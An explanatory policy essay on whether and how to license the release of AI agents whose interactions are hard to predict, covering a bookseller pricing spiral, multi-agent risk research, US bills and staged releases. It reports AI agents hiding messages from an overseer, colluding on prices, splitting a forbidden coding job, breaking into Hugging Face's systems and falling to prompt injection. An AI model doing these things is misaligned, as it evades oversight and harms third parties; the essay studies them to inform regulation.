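# Regulating the release of AI agents whose interactions are hard to predict

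## Why agents that pass their tests alone can fail together

An AI agent is an AI model that runs in a loop with tools such as a web browser, a payment account or a code editor. It plans a step, acts, observes the result and acts again. Two or more agents whose actions affect one another form a multi-agent system, whether or not one organisation runs them all. For example, a buyer's agent has instructions to find a used car for under $9,000, and a dealer's agent has instructions to get the highest price it can. The two exchange offers until they agree or one breaks off. Each agent's actions depend on the other's, and the company that built the buyer's agent may never have seen the dealer's agent.

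Release means making an agent, or the model behind it, available for use outside the organisation that built it. A release gate is a condition that the developer must meet first, such as passing a test or obtaining a certificate or licence. Testing so far mostly covers one system at a time. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025), a survey from the Cooperative AI Foundation, observes that developers build and test their systems in isolation even though the systems will soon interact. Testing every combination is impractical, because a market with 100 different agents contains 4,950 pairs and 161,700 groups of three, even before any agent is updated. Policymakers must decide whether to have a release gate for harms that come from combinations of agents, and what developers should have to do to pass it.

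### The booksellers' pricing programs

The problem is older than today's agents, and a clear example involves two very simple programs. In the spring of 2011, a researcher in the biologist Michael Eisen's laboratory went to Amazon to buy *The Making of a Fly*, an out-of-print developmental biology book. Used copies started at $35.54, but the two new copies were listed at $1,730,045.91 and, according to Gawker's *Why Amazon Charged $23,698,655.93 for a Genetics Textbook*, $2,198,177.95.

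The next day both prices were higher. In *Amazon’s $23,698,655.93 book about flies*, Eisen describes watching the page until the pattern was clear. Once a day, a seller called profnath set its price at 0.9983 times the price of its rival, bordeebook. A few hours later, bordeebook reset its price to 1.270589 times profnath's.

Each rule makes commercial sense. Profnath presumably had a copy and wanted to be slightly cheaper than every other seller. Eisen guesses that bordeebook had no copy and would have to buy one elsewhere before it could ship, so it added a margin of 27 percent. Some buyers might pay the extra because bordeebook had far more good customer ratings than most sellers.

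If bordeebook's price is P, profnath moves to 0.9983P, and bordeebook then moves to 1.270589 × 0.9983P, or about 1.268P. After n rounds the price is P × 1.268ⁿ, so it doubles roughly every three days. A book that starts at $100 costs about $1,080 after ten rounds, $11,600 after twenty and $1.35 million after forty, and it passes $23 million at round 52. The recorded prices fit this formula closely, rising from $2,198,177.95 to a peak of $23,698,655.93 on 18 April, a factor of 10.78, which is ten rounds. Somebody evidently noticed on 19 April, when profnath's price fell to $106.23 and bordeebook's followed it down to $134.97.

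A tester who gave profnath's program a list of rival prices would have seen it undercut each one by 0.17 percent, as its owner intended. Bordeebook's program would have passed its own test just as easily. The fault was in the product of the numbers by which the two programs multiplied each other's prices, and neither seller knew both numbers. Prices would have risen without limit if bordeebook's markup was above about 0.17 percent, and fallen if it was smaller.

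The example is a limited argument for joint testing. Eisen points out that the programs lacked a built-in sanity check, and a reviewer who looked at either one alone could have asked for a maximum price. Eisen also reports no sale at the absurd prices. But each program did only one multiplication. A reviewer of an agent that reads messages, makes plans and changes its approach has no such short formula to check, and the right limit to ask for is much less obvious.

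### Miscoordination, conflict and collusion

Hammond and colleagues sort the failures of agent groups by what the agents are trying to do and by whether people want them to cooperate.

Miscoordination occurs when agents have the same goal but their actions still clash. Hammond and colleagues took two copies of GPT-3.5, an early OpenAI language model, and trained one on American driving conventions, where drivers pull over to the right for an emergency vehicle, and the other on Indian conventions, where they pull over to the left. Both had the goal of clearing a path. In 40 simulated scenes the pair failed 31 times, while copies without the extra training failed twice. The researchers built the clash into the experiment and the models are now very old, so the failure rate can't be applied to real traffic. But the experiment does show that each model's behaviour was correct or dangerous depending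 on which convention the other model followed. Hammond and colleagues expect this kind of failure to become less common as agents get better at communicating, except where they have no time to do so.

Conflict arises when agents with different goals reach one outcome even though another would have been better for at least one of them and worse for none. In one of the survey's examples, an assistant reserves a table at every restaurant in town so that its user can decide later. This serves the user very well but becomes a nuisance once everybody has such an assistant. The survey also cites GovSim, a 2024 benchmark in which groups of agents share a fishing lake, a common pasture or a limit on pollution. Of 15 language models, even the most advanced kept the resource from collapsing in only 54 percent of cases.

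Today's models are far more capable than those of 2024, but greater capability may not prevent these failures. According to the survey, conflict and collusion can get worse as agents improve, because they arise from the agents' goals rather than from a lack of skill.

Collusion is cooperation that people do not want, usually because it harms a third party. German petrol stations began to adopt adaptive pricing algorithms widely in 2017. According to research described in a survey by Hammond and colleagues, adoption raised margins by 28 percent in markets with two competitors and by 9 percent in non-monopoly markets generally. This evidence is indirect, since the researchers inferred collusion from the margins. Nobody needs to have told the software to collude, because a program that learns from results can learn that high prices are profitable when the rival's program has learned the same.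 Reading the agents' messages may not expose collusion. In an experiment from the same survey, GPT-4 got hidden messages past an equally capable overseer 26 percent of the time, compared with 18 percent for GPT-3.5.

The booksellers' spiral does not fit neatly under any of these headings, since neither program was pursuing much of anything. It belongs with what the survey calls risk factors, the mechanisms through which groups fail whatever their members' goals. There are seven:

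- Information asymmetries: a dealer's agent that knows about a faulty gearbox can mislead a buyer's agent, and an honest dealer's agent may be unable to prove that the gearbox is sound.
- Network effects: small errors spread and grow along chains of agents, as when GPT-3.5 rewrote 100 news articles eight times over and the share of factual questions it could still answer correctly from them fell from about 96 percent to under 60.
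- Selection pressures: training and customers' choices preserve the agents that win, and aggression or deceit sometimes wins.
- Destabilising dynamics: agents that react to one another can enter feedback loops, as the booksellers' programs did and as trading algorithms did in the 2010 Flash Crash, a sudden plunge in American share prices.
- Commitment and trust: agents that cannot make believable promises miss good deals, while agents that can make believable promises can make believable threats too.
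- Emergent agency: a group may acquire a goal or an ability that none of its members has, although in early 2025 the authors knew of no case among advanced agents.
- Multi-agent security: an attacker can divide a forbidden job between models, and in one experiment a strong, careful model and a weak, careless one together produced vulnerable code 43 percent of the time, where single models managed it less than 3 percent of the time.

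### Why safety does not add up

A test result describes how an agent behaves in particular surroundings. When an agent works among other agents, they are part of its surroundings, but testing it alone leaves them out or replaces them with something simpler.

The booksellers' pricing rules are an example. Profnath's rule was f(p) = 0.9983p and bordeebook's was g(p) = 1.270589p, where p is the other seller's price. Either rule gives a reasonable answer for any price between $10 and $1,000. In the market, however, g was applied to the output of f every day, and the result was fed back into f. Testing f and g separately, however many times, does not test that loop.

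In *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems*, a guide for organisations whose agents run on large language models (LLMs), Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2025) write that "a collection of safe agents does not imply a safe collection of agents". In their hypothetical example, a manufacturer uses a chain of agents. A sophisticated forecasting agent misreads one bar chart and predicts demand of 105,000 units instead of 10,500. The purchasing agent acts on the forecast and places rush orders at premium prices. The planning agent then receives the same inflated figure. Only the forecasting agent made a mistake, and testing the purchasing agent with correct forecasts would have found nothing wrong.

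Agents can fail together even when each is aligned, meaning that it acts according to the values and preferences of the person or organisation it serves. Hammond and colleagues argue that this can happen, with disastrous results, even when the agents are capable and have very similar objectives. An agent that serves its owner faithfully will pursue its owner's interests even when they conflict with other people's.

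So a test result can also go out of date when the agent hasn't changed. If the dealer replaces its agent, the buyer's agent is now dealing with a different agent, and its old test result may no longer hold. Reid and colleagues advise retesting an agent after an update, but when the agents belong to independent companies, one company's update may mean that another company's unchanged agent needs retesting.

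Groups can also be more reliable than individual agents, because agents that vote on an answer or average their estimates can correct one another's errors. This works to the extent that their errors are independent, and agents that share an underlying model tend to fail on the same inputs. So a regulator cannot tell whether agents are safe together just from knowing that they form a group or that each one has been certified.

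### One organisation or many

The difficulty of the problem depends a good deal on who runs the agents. The guide by Reid and colleagues covers only the easier case, in which one organisation controls how all the agents are set up. A company may have a personnel agent that registers new employees, a technical agent that gives them accounts and a finance agent that puts them on the payroll. The company has everything it needs to carry out a system-level test, which means running the three together in their intended setting, before it relies on them. If they work badly together, it can change any of them or switch them all off.

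When the agents belong to independent organisations, nobody is in that position. The agents may have opposed goals and no common way to communicate, and their underlying models often come from different developers. Developers could agree to test their agents against one another, but Hammond and colleagues point out that commercial secrecy is an obstacle. In an intermediate case, separate companies use the same model, and copies of it interact while serving different owners.

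Independent ownership also weakens the reward for good behaviour. In *When AIs Become Unruly Swarms*, Bariach and Law (2026) imagine a hundred fishing boats that hear a radio warning about whales. Ninety turn back, while ten carry on and come home with a full catch. They ask how many will turn back next time. Similarly, if owners prefer whichever agent gets them more, developers of careful agents will lose customers, and a developer cannot fix that by making its own agent more careful.

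A single organisation may now put thousands of agents to work on one problem. In September 2026 OpenAI announced that its agents had shown that the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow, can "blow up". Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* puts the number of agents at 10,000. According to OpenAI's account, as quoted by the software developer Simon Willison, they reached the result about 88 hours after the first agent started and sent 2.7 million messages. That is more than eight messages a second, far more than any human supervisor could read. Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026) reports that the company put the cost in the "millions of dollars".

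There is much less evidence about independent agents. In early 2025, Hammond and colleagues described groups of advanced agents as relatively rare, though some already traded million-dollar assets or recommended actions to military commanders. In November 2026, Bariach and Law still described open encounters between rival agents largely as something about to happen. So far, the concern rests on experiments, on simpler software such as pricing programs, and on the direction in which agents are developing, rather than on a record of disasters.

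### Where someone can step in

A developer or a regulator can act at four points. The first is training. Hammond and colleagues suggest that development standards could caution against training that rewards strategic behaviour and deception, if it makes agents more prone to conflict. The second is internal use, when a developer runs agents for its own purposes. OpenAI's 10,000 agents ran on a model that the public could not use, so a check at release would not have covered them.

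Release is the third point. It is attractive because it happens at a definite moment and there is a definite party to hold responsible. For an open-weight model, whose developer publishes the trained parameters for anyone to run or alter, it may also be the last moment of real control. But at release, no one has yet seen the agent among the other agents it will meet.

The last is operation, where Hammond and colleagues mention enforced pauses when a system's behaviour crosses a threshold, limits on how often agents may update what they have learned, and limits on how many may interact. These measures act on what the agents actually do together, though perhaps only after the harm has begun.

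Four views on what to require follow from this:

- Official approval: a public authority must license an agent before release, perhaps relying on certification, which is a finding by the authority or an accredited body that the agent meets a published standard.
- Growing numbers: developers may release agents, but in steps, and they must measure the effects of each step before they add more.
- Rules for meeting places: the duties fall mainly on the markets and platforms where agents deal with one another.
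- Existing law: no new check at release, with liability and the rules already in force left to deal with harm.

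## The case for official approval before release

Support for requiring developers to get a public authority's approval before release has risen and fallen. OpenAI once openly advocated licences for powerful models, as the Washington think tank CSIS recounts in *Toward a Federal Framework*. The federal government then turned against regulation, and attention moved to safety frameworks that developers write and publish themselves. As of December 2026, Congress is considering licensing again.

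The safety argument for it has four premises and a conclusion:

1. When agents interact badly, much of the harm falls on people who neither built them nor chose to use them.
2. No single developer gains enough from preventing the harm to pay for preventing it.
3. The harm can spread faster than people can respond.
4. Released agents may be impossible to recall.
5. So the burden of proof belongs before release: a developer should have to show that an agent is acceptably safe before anybody outside can use it.

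### Who is hurt and who would pay to prevent it

Agents can hurt people who never chose them. German drivers paid the higher margins that followed the spread of pricing algorithms, and they had no say in which software the petrol stations bought. Often, though, the person harmed is the developer's own customer. If a buyer's agent overpays for a used car, the buyer bears the loss, but can complain to the developer and switch to another agent. Activities that can harm outsiders also don't usually need permission in advance. A dog's owner pays for a bite afterwards, but doesn't have to prove beforehand that the dog is safe. Harm to outsiders is therefore a good reason for some public rule, but a rule that applies before release needs further support.

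Suppose a joint test costs $2 million and would prevent $50 million of expected harm, shared equally among 100 developers. A developer that paid for the test alone would avoid only $500,000 of losses, so none has an incentive to pay for it, although together they would be $48 million better off.

The weak point in this argument is the number of developers. The Institute for Security and Technology, in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), counts roughly five frontier laboratories, the companies that build the most advanced models. With five equal developers, each would bear $10 million of the harm, and any one of them would gain by paying for the whole test itself. But this assumes that developers and their customers bear all the harm. If outsiders bear nine-tenths of it, each developer bears only $1 million, and again none would pay for the test. With so few developers, the incentive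 problem is therefore serious mainly when the harm falls on outsiders.

Senator Adam Schiff writes in *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands* (2026) that the biggest AI companies are "clamoring for regulation", which makes sense if each would accept a burden as long as its rivals had to bear it too. But a company that wants a common rule may not want one that could stop its own products. Anthropic circulated a draft bill to lawmakers in autumn 2026. Hashim writes in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* (2026) that the draft would arguably make it legally harder to prevent a dangerous release than it is now.

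### Speed and recall

The speed of agents is a reason to check them before release mainly where the damage is complete within seconds and nobody can reverse it, as when an agent sends away money or publishes a secret. Large groups of agents act faster than people can follow. OpenAI's 10,000 agents exchanged more than eight messages a second for days. But that is also a reason to use automatic brakes, which work as fast as the agents do and don't depend on anybody having predicted the problem. Some harm is also slow enough for a person to stop. The booksellers' prices doubled about every three days, and a person could have stopped them at any time, but nobody looked.

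Whether anyone can recall an agent depends on where it runs. Nobody can take back the copies of an open-weight model, but many commercial agents run on computers that the developer owns or rents, so the developer can switch them off. The AI Kill Switch Act, which Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced in July 2026, would require developers of the most powerful systems to keep the technical ability to throttle, suspend or shut them down (*REPS LIEU AND MORAN INTRODUCE BILL TO REQUIRE KILL SWITCH*, Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, 2026). If every developer had such a switch and used it in time, the fourth premise would hold only for open-weight models and stolen copies.

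A switch is useful only if someone knows when to use it. That same month, an agent broke into the systems of Hugging Face, an AI software platform. Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion five days before OpenAI announced that the agent was its own, according to Tech Policy Press's *July 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (2026). Interactions between agents make it harder to know when to use the switch. If agents from four developers push one another into a damaging loop, each developer may find its own agent working as intended. Shutting down any of the four might end the loop, but it would also cut off that agent's customers, so each developer would prefer that another one did it.

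### Who bears the burden of proof

When the evidence about an agent's safety is unclear, the agent goes on sale if the regulator has to prove it dangerous, but stays off the market if the developer has to prove it safe enough. For harms that depend on combinations of agents, the evidence will be unclear most of the time, so who bears the burden of proof will decide most cases.

Representative Celeste Maloy, a Utah Republican, argues that AI companies "ought to be able to show they've done their homework" before their systems go into wide use (*Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026).

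But a check has costs as well as benefits, and the two can be compared. Let p be the chance that a release leads to serious harm, H the cost of that harm, and q the chance that a check before release would reveal the problem. Let d be the number of days that the check takes, B the benefit lost on each of those days, and C the cost of the check itself. The check is worth requiring if

q × p × H > B × d + C.

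Suppose that p is 1 percent and H is $10 billion. If the check would catch half of such problems, it saves $50 million on average. A delay of 30 days at $1 million a day, plus $2 million for testing, costs $32 million, so the check is worthwhile. If it would catch only a tenth of the problems, it saves $10 million, which is less than it costs. These numbers are invented, but they illustrate a gap in the argument. Harm to outsiders, weak incentives, speed and the difficulty of recall all increase p or H, but none of them increases q, the share of problems the check would catch. Making the check compulsory doesn't increase q either.

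The most damaging objection to official approval is that nobody knows how much testing is enough, and some people who want more oversight accept it. *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate*, an opinion piece in the Washington Examiner, supports independent testing of models but concedes that researchers "still can't say when we've tested enough to call a system safe". A regulator in that position must either refuse nearly every agent or approve agents on weak evidence, giving them an official endorsement they haven't earned.

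Supporters reply that compulsory testing would create the missing science. The Washington Examiner piece proposes that the government license private testing organisations to draw investment and talent into a field that now consists of a few small groups, such as METR and Apollo Research, which depend on whatever access they can negotiate. An earlier Senate bill, the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*, would have set up a testing programme partly to give lawmakers data for later rules. Building this knowledge is a sensible reason to start testing early, but a weaker reason to let the first, crude tests decide what may be released.

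### How the three bills would work

*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three proposals for federal oversight of advanced AI that were under discussion in early December 2026. Each would create a new regulator in the Commerce Department and a system of evaluations, and would let the government block dangerous models. None would override stronger state laws. The proposals differ in who does the testing and what a developer needs before it may go ahead.

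| | FRONTIER Act (revised) | MONITOR Act | SAFE AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main sponsor | Rep. Lori Trahan | Sen. Adam Schiff | Reps. Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy |
| Who tests | Independent verification organisations | Independent verification organisations | Government evaluators inside the companies |
| Condition for release | No binding federal safety standard | Approval in advance | Government-set safety standards |
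| Status, December 2026 | Revision of a bill introduced in July | Introduced on 3 December | Discussion draft |

MONITOR is the only one of the three that is a full licensing regime. It would make it unlawful for a developer to release an advanced model without first obtaining approval. Targeted News Service carried Schiff's announcement of the bill on 3 December.

Under SAFE, government evaluators would test a model both before the developer used it internally and before it went to customers. The model would have to meet the government's standards, and the Commerce Secretary could block it if it seemed unacceptably dangerous. Developers would also be liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties. Hashim and colleagues consider SAFE the strongest of the three, partly because it would let the government limit how fast a developer's models gain capabilities. Their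 main complaint is that most of its measures would not take effect for 18 months, although the Commerce Secretary would almost immediately get emergency powers to halt a model.

The FRONTIER Act has changed the most. Jay Obernolte, a Republican, introduced it on 23 July as H.R. 9925, with Trahan, a Democrat, among the cosponsors. The bill came seven weeks after its discussion draft, according to *Congress Moves at Tech Pace*, an analysis on the forum LessWrong. At that stage the sponsors wanted uniform national standards instead of a patchwork of state rules, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). Trahan's revision leaves stronger state laws in place, and Obernolte has not formally joined it.

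The July text of the *FRONTIER Act* (2026), in the U.S. Congress, sets out in detail how duties could grow with the size of the developer. It applies to a "frontier model", which is a general-purpose model that took more than 10²⁶ computing operations to train. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from the Office of Rep. Trahan confirms that the count includes later modifications as well as the original training run. The European Union's AI Act applies its strictest duties for general-purpose models from a tenth of that figure. Above the American threshold there are three tiers:

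- Every developer must publish a report before it deploys a new model, or at the same time. The report covers the model's intended use, the restrictions on it and the results of any assessment of catastrophic risk.
- A large developer, with revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion of spending on AI development over three years, must also publish a safety framework and pay for an independent audit every year.
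- A very large developer, with revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion of such spending, must also hire an independent verification organisation, which needs a licence from the government. It assesses the developer continuously and reports to the government at least every six months.

The July text therefore licenses inspectors, not models. A large developer must register and may not operate a frontier model without a current disclosure statement, but the statement only gives the company's names, addresses, owners and contacts. The safety framework must explain how the developer itself reviews its test results and decides whether to deploy. The reporting rules set no waiting period, and the report may appear on the day of release. A developer could release several models between two of the verifier's reports.

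Verification would not start quickly either. The regulator would have 180 days to write the licensing rules. Once the first verifier was licensed, a very large developer would have up to a year to hire one. Those deadlines alone add up to about 18 months, the same delay that Hashim and colleagues criticise in SAFE.

None of the three bills is law. Unpassed bills lapse when a Congress ends, and the current one ends on 3 January 2027, so the sponsors will very probably have to reintroduce them. Democrats will then control Congress, which may help, but the president would still have to sign them.

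### Voluntary testing at the Commerce Department

Five American developers already let the government test models before release. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology, does the testing. OpenAI and Anthropic signed agreements in August 2024. In May 2026 CAISI added Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI and announced that it had renegotiated the two older agreements to reflect the Trump administration's priorities, according to MeriTalk's *CAISI Enters Security Testing Agreements with Google, Microsoft, and xAI*.

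A developer gives CAISI access to an unreleased model, and CAISI evaluates the model's capabilities and security. According to Digital Policy Alert's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation signed frontier AI national security testing*, developers may provide versions with reduced safeguards or none, which lets testers see what the model could do if somebody got past its protections. The agreements also cover assessment after release. CAISI had completed more than 40 assessments by May 2026, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models*.

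In June 2026 President Trump signed an executive order that asks developers to submit frontier models for a voluntary 30-day review, as Obernolte and Trahan explain in *America Needs One National Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (Bloomberg Government, 2026). Developers can formally decline the review or release a model that did badly in it, but in practice they may face more pressure to comply. Hashim and colleagues write that MONITOR's approval requirement would in effect formalise the administration's current approach. They also report that a White House task force has given frontier developers until 31 December to hire external safety auditors.

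One advantage of a voluntary scheme over a licence is that CAISI can report that a test was inconclusive without having to decide whether a company may sell its product, so neither side has much reason to fight over how to read the result. But the companies can leave. They are most likely to want to when a test goes badly or a rival is about to release something better, which is also when the public most needs the test.

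Capacity limits both kinds of scheme. The Institute for Security and Technology warns that a pre-release check of this kind can constrain developers only to the extent that CAISI has the staff and tools to keep up with every frontier release. If CAISI began its 40 assessments when it signed the first agreements, it averaged about two a month. That pace might be enough for a handful of developers that each release a few important models a year, but it would fall far short of covering the agents that other companies build on those models.

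### One model at a time

The FRONTIER Act's July text defines its subject in a way that leaves out most of the ways in which groups of agents fail. Developers and verifiers have to assess "catastrophic risk". This must arise from a single incident, and it must involve more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage to property. The model must also have done one of a few listed things:

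- given help with a chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or cyber weapon that is not publicly available
- carried out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it
- evaded the control of its developer or user

If thousands of trading agents reacted to one another and share prices collapsed, no agent would have done anything on the list. The text also excludes "the loss of value of equity" from property, so even a trillion-dollar fall in share prices would not count as damage. Price collusion is not on the list either, and it would be hard to call a single incident because it takes a little money from each of many customers over months or years.

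Another clause excludes harm that a model causes in combination with other software if the model "did not materially contribute" to it. This is reasonable when a model plays a trivial part in a disaster caused by others. But in a harmful loop among a thousand agents, each developer can argue, perhaps correctly, that its own agent's part was trivial.

The threshold, which is based on training effort, has a similar effect. It picks out the models that are most dangerous on their own, but harmful interactions can also occur among much weaker systems, or between strong agents and weak ones. The booksellers' programs and the copies of GPT-3.5 that clashed over driving conventions all fall far below the threshold.

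The July text's definitions, its transparency duties and the matters a verifier must assess all concern a single developer's models and safety practices, and none requires testing agents together. A developer must publish a new report if it significantly changes how its model is deployed, for instance by adding a feature, but not if a rival releases an agent that its own agents will meet. A regulator could partly fill this gap, since the text lets it set minimum requirements for assessments, and those might include joint tests. It would still have to connect each test to catastrophic risk as the bill defines it.

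Hashim and colleagues describe the evaluations in the other two bills, MONITOR and SAFE, as tests of models, and they mention no duty to test agents together. Digital Policy Alert describes the CAISI agreements in the same way. Schiff has at least part of the problem in mind, because he has warned that developers are losing control of "rogue collusive AI agents". But collusion among one developer's agents is an easier case than collusion among agents from different developers.

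CAISI, however, could test unreleased models from rival developers together, which no company can do. It may hold such models from all five developers at the same time, and the developers have already agreed to let it see them. It could run the models against one another without showing any developer a rival's work, which would protect commercial secrets. Five models make only 26 groups of two or more. Testing every group would not cover all the tools and instructions that customers later give to agents, but it would be far more than anyone is now required to do.

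### Licensing by behaviour

Two academic proposals would replace computing power with a measure of how an agent behaves. Both address a weakness of the 10²⁶ threshold, which is that two agents built on the same model can differ greatly in what they do without supervision.

In *Regulating the Agency of LLM-based Agents* (2025), Boddy and Joseph propose measuring agency separately from intelligence. They divide agency into preference rigidity (how firmly an agent holds to its preferences), independent operation (how far it acts without human involvement), and goal persistence (how long it keeps pursuing a goal). A mediocre system that pursued a sales target for weeks would score much higher on the last two than a very intelligent one that answered a question and stopped.

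To measure these properties, they use representation engineering, a family of methods for reading and changing a language model's internal state. At each layer, this state is a long list of numbers, h. Researchers typically give the model pairs of prompts that differ in one property, such as persisting with a goal or dropping it, and find the direction v in which the two internal states differ. The product v · h gives a score for that property, and adding or subtracting a multiple of v can strengthen or weaken the behaviour. A regulator could therefore make tests compulsory and set standard levels of agency, with lower limits for sensitive fields and an absolute ceiling for the most dangerous cases. The authors also suggest that insurers could charge more for agents with higher agency.

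Measuring an AI agent's agency would appeal to a licensing authority because it could write a numerical limit into the licence. But the measurement describes one agent, and a thousand agents that each meet the limit could still show emergent agency as a group. Lower agency also isn't always safer when agents interact. An agent with very flexible preferences won't fight stubbornly over a resource, but another agent may easily persuade it to do something harmful. The method also requires access to a model's internal state, which a company that only rents the model doesn't have.

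Osogami's *AI agents should be regulated based on autonomous action sequences* (2025) proposes regulating agents by the sequence of actions they take by themselves, including the number of consecutive steps without human supervision. Osogami argues that training thresholds are a poor guide to agents whose abilities come largely from the computing they do while they run. Action sequences are also easier to observe, because regulators can count actions without measuring the state of the world that the actions change, which other ways of estimating an agent's impact require.

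Long sequences are harder to check because the possibilities multiply with each step. An agent that chooses among ten actions at each step has 1,000 possible sequences of three steps, but 10²⁰ sequences of twenty. A tester can try all 1,000 but almost none of the 10²⁰. A step limit would also have helped in the booksellers' case. If a person had been required to approve the prices after every ten rounds, a $100 book would have reached about $1,080 before somebody looked at it.

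Steps are difficult to count when agents work in groups. If ten agents each have a limit of 50 steps and pass a job from one to the next, the job can run for 500 steps without any agent exceeding its limit. Steps would have to be counted across the whole job, even when the agents belong to different companies. Supervision would also take a lot of work. If OpenAI's mathematical agents had needed a person's approval after every 50 messages, their 2.7 million messages would have required 54,000 approvals in 88 hours, or about ten a minute, which is too fast for people to really supervise the agents.

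### Agents that should not be built

Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues go further in *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* (2025). They rank AI systems by how much control the user gives up. At the lowest level, the model's output has no influence on what the program does next. At successively higher levels, the model chooses between paths laid down by a programmer, chooses which tools to use and how, and decides whether to continue with further steps. At the highest level, it writes and runs new code, so its designers no longer set the limits of what it can do.

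"Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed" examines the values at stake at each level of agent autonomy, such as safety, privacy and accuracy, and concludes that the risks to people grow as users give up control. It gives the most weight to safety. One of its examples is from 1980, when computers falsely indicated that more than 2,000 Soviet missiles were heading for North America. People discovered the error by comparing the alarm with other warning systems, and a fully autonomous system might have had nobody to do that.

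This position avoids the problem of weak tests, because it doesn't require a regulator to know which fully autonomous agents are safe. It also gives up the most benefits, since nobody could use the safe ones. A ban on agents that write and run code would now be hard to maintain, because commercial coding agents do this every day and many companies depend on them. A more practical version would forbid agents to run code outside limits set by a person, and a licence could include that condition.

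The scale has the same limitation as the measures of agency and steps when applied to harm from interactions. The booksellers' programs would rank at the very bottom because their owners had fixed every rule in advance, yet the owners still lost control of the prices. A ban on full autonomy would remove some of the agents most capable of doing damage but leave many modest ones to interact as before.

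Hammond and colleagues describe the dangers of multi-agent systems at length but are unsure what restrictions on them should contain. Their doubt seems justified, because a regulator must define something before forbidding or licensing it, and a dangerous combination of agents usually has no name, owner or fixed membership.

### What the licence would cover

Every one of these regimes has to choose what it approves, and there are at least four candidates.

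The model is the most convenient thing to approve, because only a handful of developers would apply and a single decision would cover every agent built on the model. The three bills in Congress take this approach. But a car buyer's agent and a dealer's agent may well run on the same approved model, with opposite instructions, different tools and different budgets. Regulators would have approved the model before anybody chose those instructions, tools and budgets, which heavily influence how the two agents treat each other.

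If the licence covered the agent, whoever gave it its instructions and tools would have to apply. The test could then include a spending limit or a rule against secret deals. But the number of applicants might rise from about five to many thousands, and most would be companies that never trained a model. Under the FRONTIER Act's July text, a company that only rents a model is not a frontier developer and has none of the duties. A regulator could require licences only for agents that handle large sums or run important services, though it would then miss harm from many small agents.

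A licence for the assembled system would cover agents in the setting where they work together. This suits a manufacturer that runs its own chain of agents and can be held responsible for it. It suits an open market less well, because the agents that make up the system can change from day to day.

The remaining option is to approve the population, meaning all the agents active in a market or on a network, whoever owns them. This matches the harm most closely, since price spirals and crashes happen to a population. But no company could apply for a licence on the population's behalf. The authority could limit the number of agents and raise the limit as evidence came in, but it would then have to decide how to divide the places among competing developers.

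## The case for releasing agents in growing numbers

Even without a licensing system, developers can limit the number of agents they release and raise the limit as evidence comes in. Some already give new agents to a few users first. The argument for requiring this is that people learn how agents interact mainly by watching them interact. A developer should therefore start with few agents, users and permissions, and measure what happens before adding more.

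Official approval depends on finding a problem before release, whereas gradual release limits the harm from a problem that was missed. Suppose a flaw in a buyer's agent costs each user $200 before anybody notices it. Releasing the agent to a million users at once would cost them $200 million, while releasing it to a thousand first would limit the loss to $200,000 and let the developer fix the flaw before anybody else gets the agent. The disadvantage is that the other 999,000 people have to wait, even if the agent has no flaw.

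A plan for the car buyer's agent might look like this (the numbers are invented):

| Step | Agents | What each agent may do | Stop if |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | Suggest offers for the user to send | Users correct more than 5 percent of offers |
| 2 | 1,000 | Send offers itself | Deals collapse twice as often as for buyers without agents |
| 3 | 10,000 | Send offers itself | Prices move 2 percent away from those in towns without agents |
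| 4 | 10,000 | Pay deposits of up to $500 | More than one deposit in 1,000 goes to a fraudulent seller |

Each step changes either the number of agents or their permissions, so the developer knows which change to suspect if something goes wrong. The developer also writes the stopping rules before seeing any results, because it will be tempted to explain away a bad result afterwards.

Each step of a release can reveal only the problems that occur during it, so it will probably miss rare ones. If one deal in 10,000 goes badly wrong, a trial of 1,000 deals has only about a 10 percent chance of including one. Raising that chance to 95 percent takes about 30,000 deals. A tenfold increase in agents also creates about a hundred times as many pairs that could interact.

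### Trusted testers and wider access

In *We Need a New Ethics for a World of AI Agents*, Gabriel, Keeling and colleagues (2025) recommend iterative deployment, which means releasing a system in stages and learning from each one. They suggest trusted-tester programmes, in which selected users uncover weaknesses under real conditions, and permission systems that limit what an agent can do. They also want long-term studies, industry-wide incident reporting and certification before release, so they see gradual release as one check among several. They don't specify how large the steps should be or what result should stop the next one.

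Anthropic released its browser agent, Claude for Chrome, in this way in 2025. The agent can read web pages, click buttons and fill in forms. One danger was prompt injection, in which somebody hides instructions in a page or an email to trick the agent. In Anthropic's 123 test cases, attacks succeeded 23.6 percent of the time without its new protections and 11.2 percent with them. Anthropic then gave the agent to 1,000 subscribers because, according to its *Piloting Claude for Chrome*, "internal testing can't replicate the full complexity of how people browse".

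The pilot began in August. Anthropic's *Claude in Chrome Release Notes* (2025) record an expansion to 10,000 users in September, to every subscriber on the expensive Max plan in November and to all paying subscribers in December, 114 days after the start. From November, users could also approve a plan and let the agent carry it out without asking again. Anthropic had said it wanted attack rates "much closer to zero" before it widened access, but it gave no figure. The release notes report no attack rate at any step, so readers can't tell from them whether the results justified each expansion.

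The pilot also avoided the settings where agents are most likely to affect one another. Anthropic blocked financial sites and asked for testers whose computers weren't used for anything safety-critical. That protected the testers, but tests by careful people on low-risk sites produce little evidence about how agents will bargain or trade. The people the testers' agents deal with also usually haven't agreed to take part.

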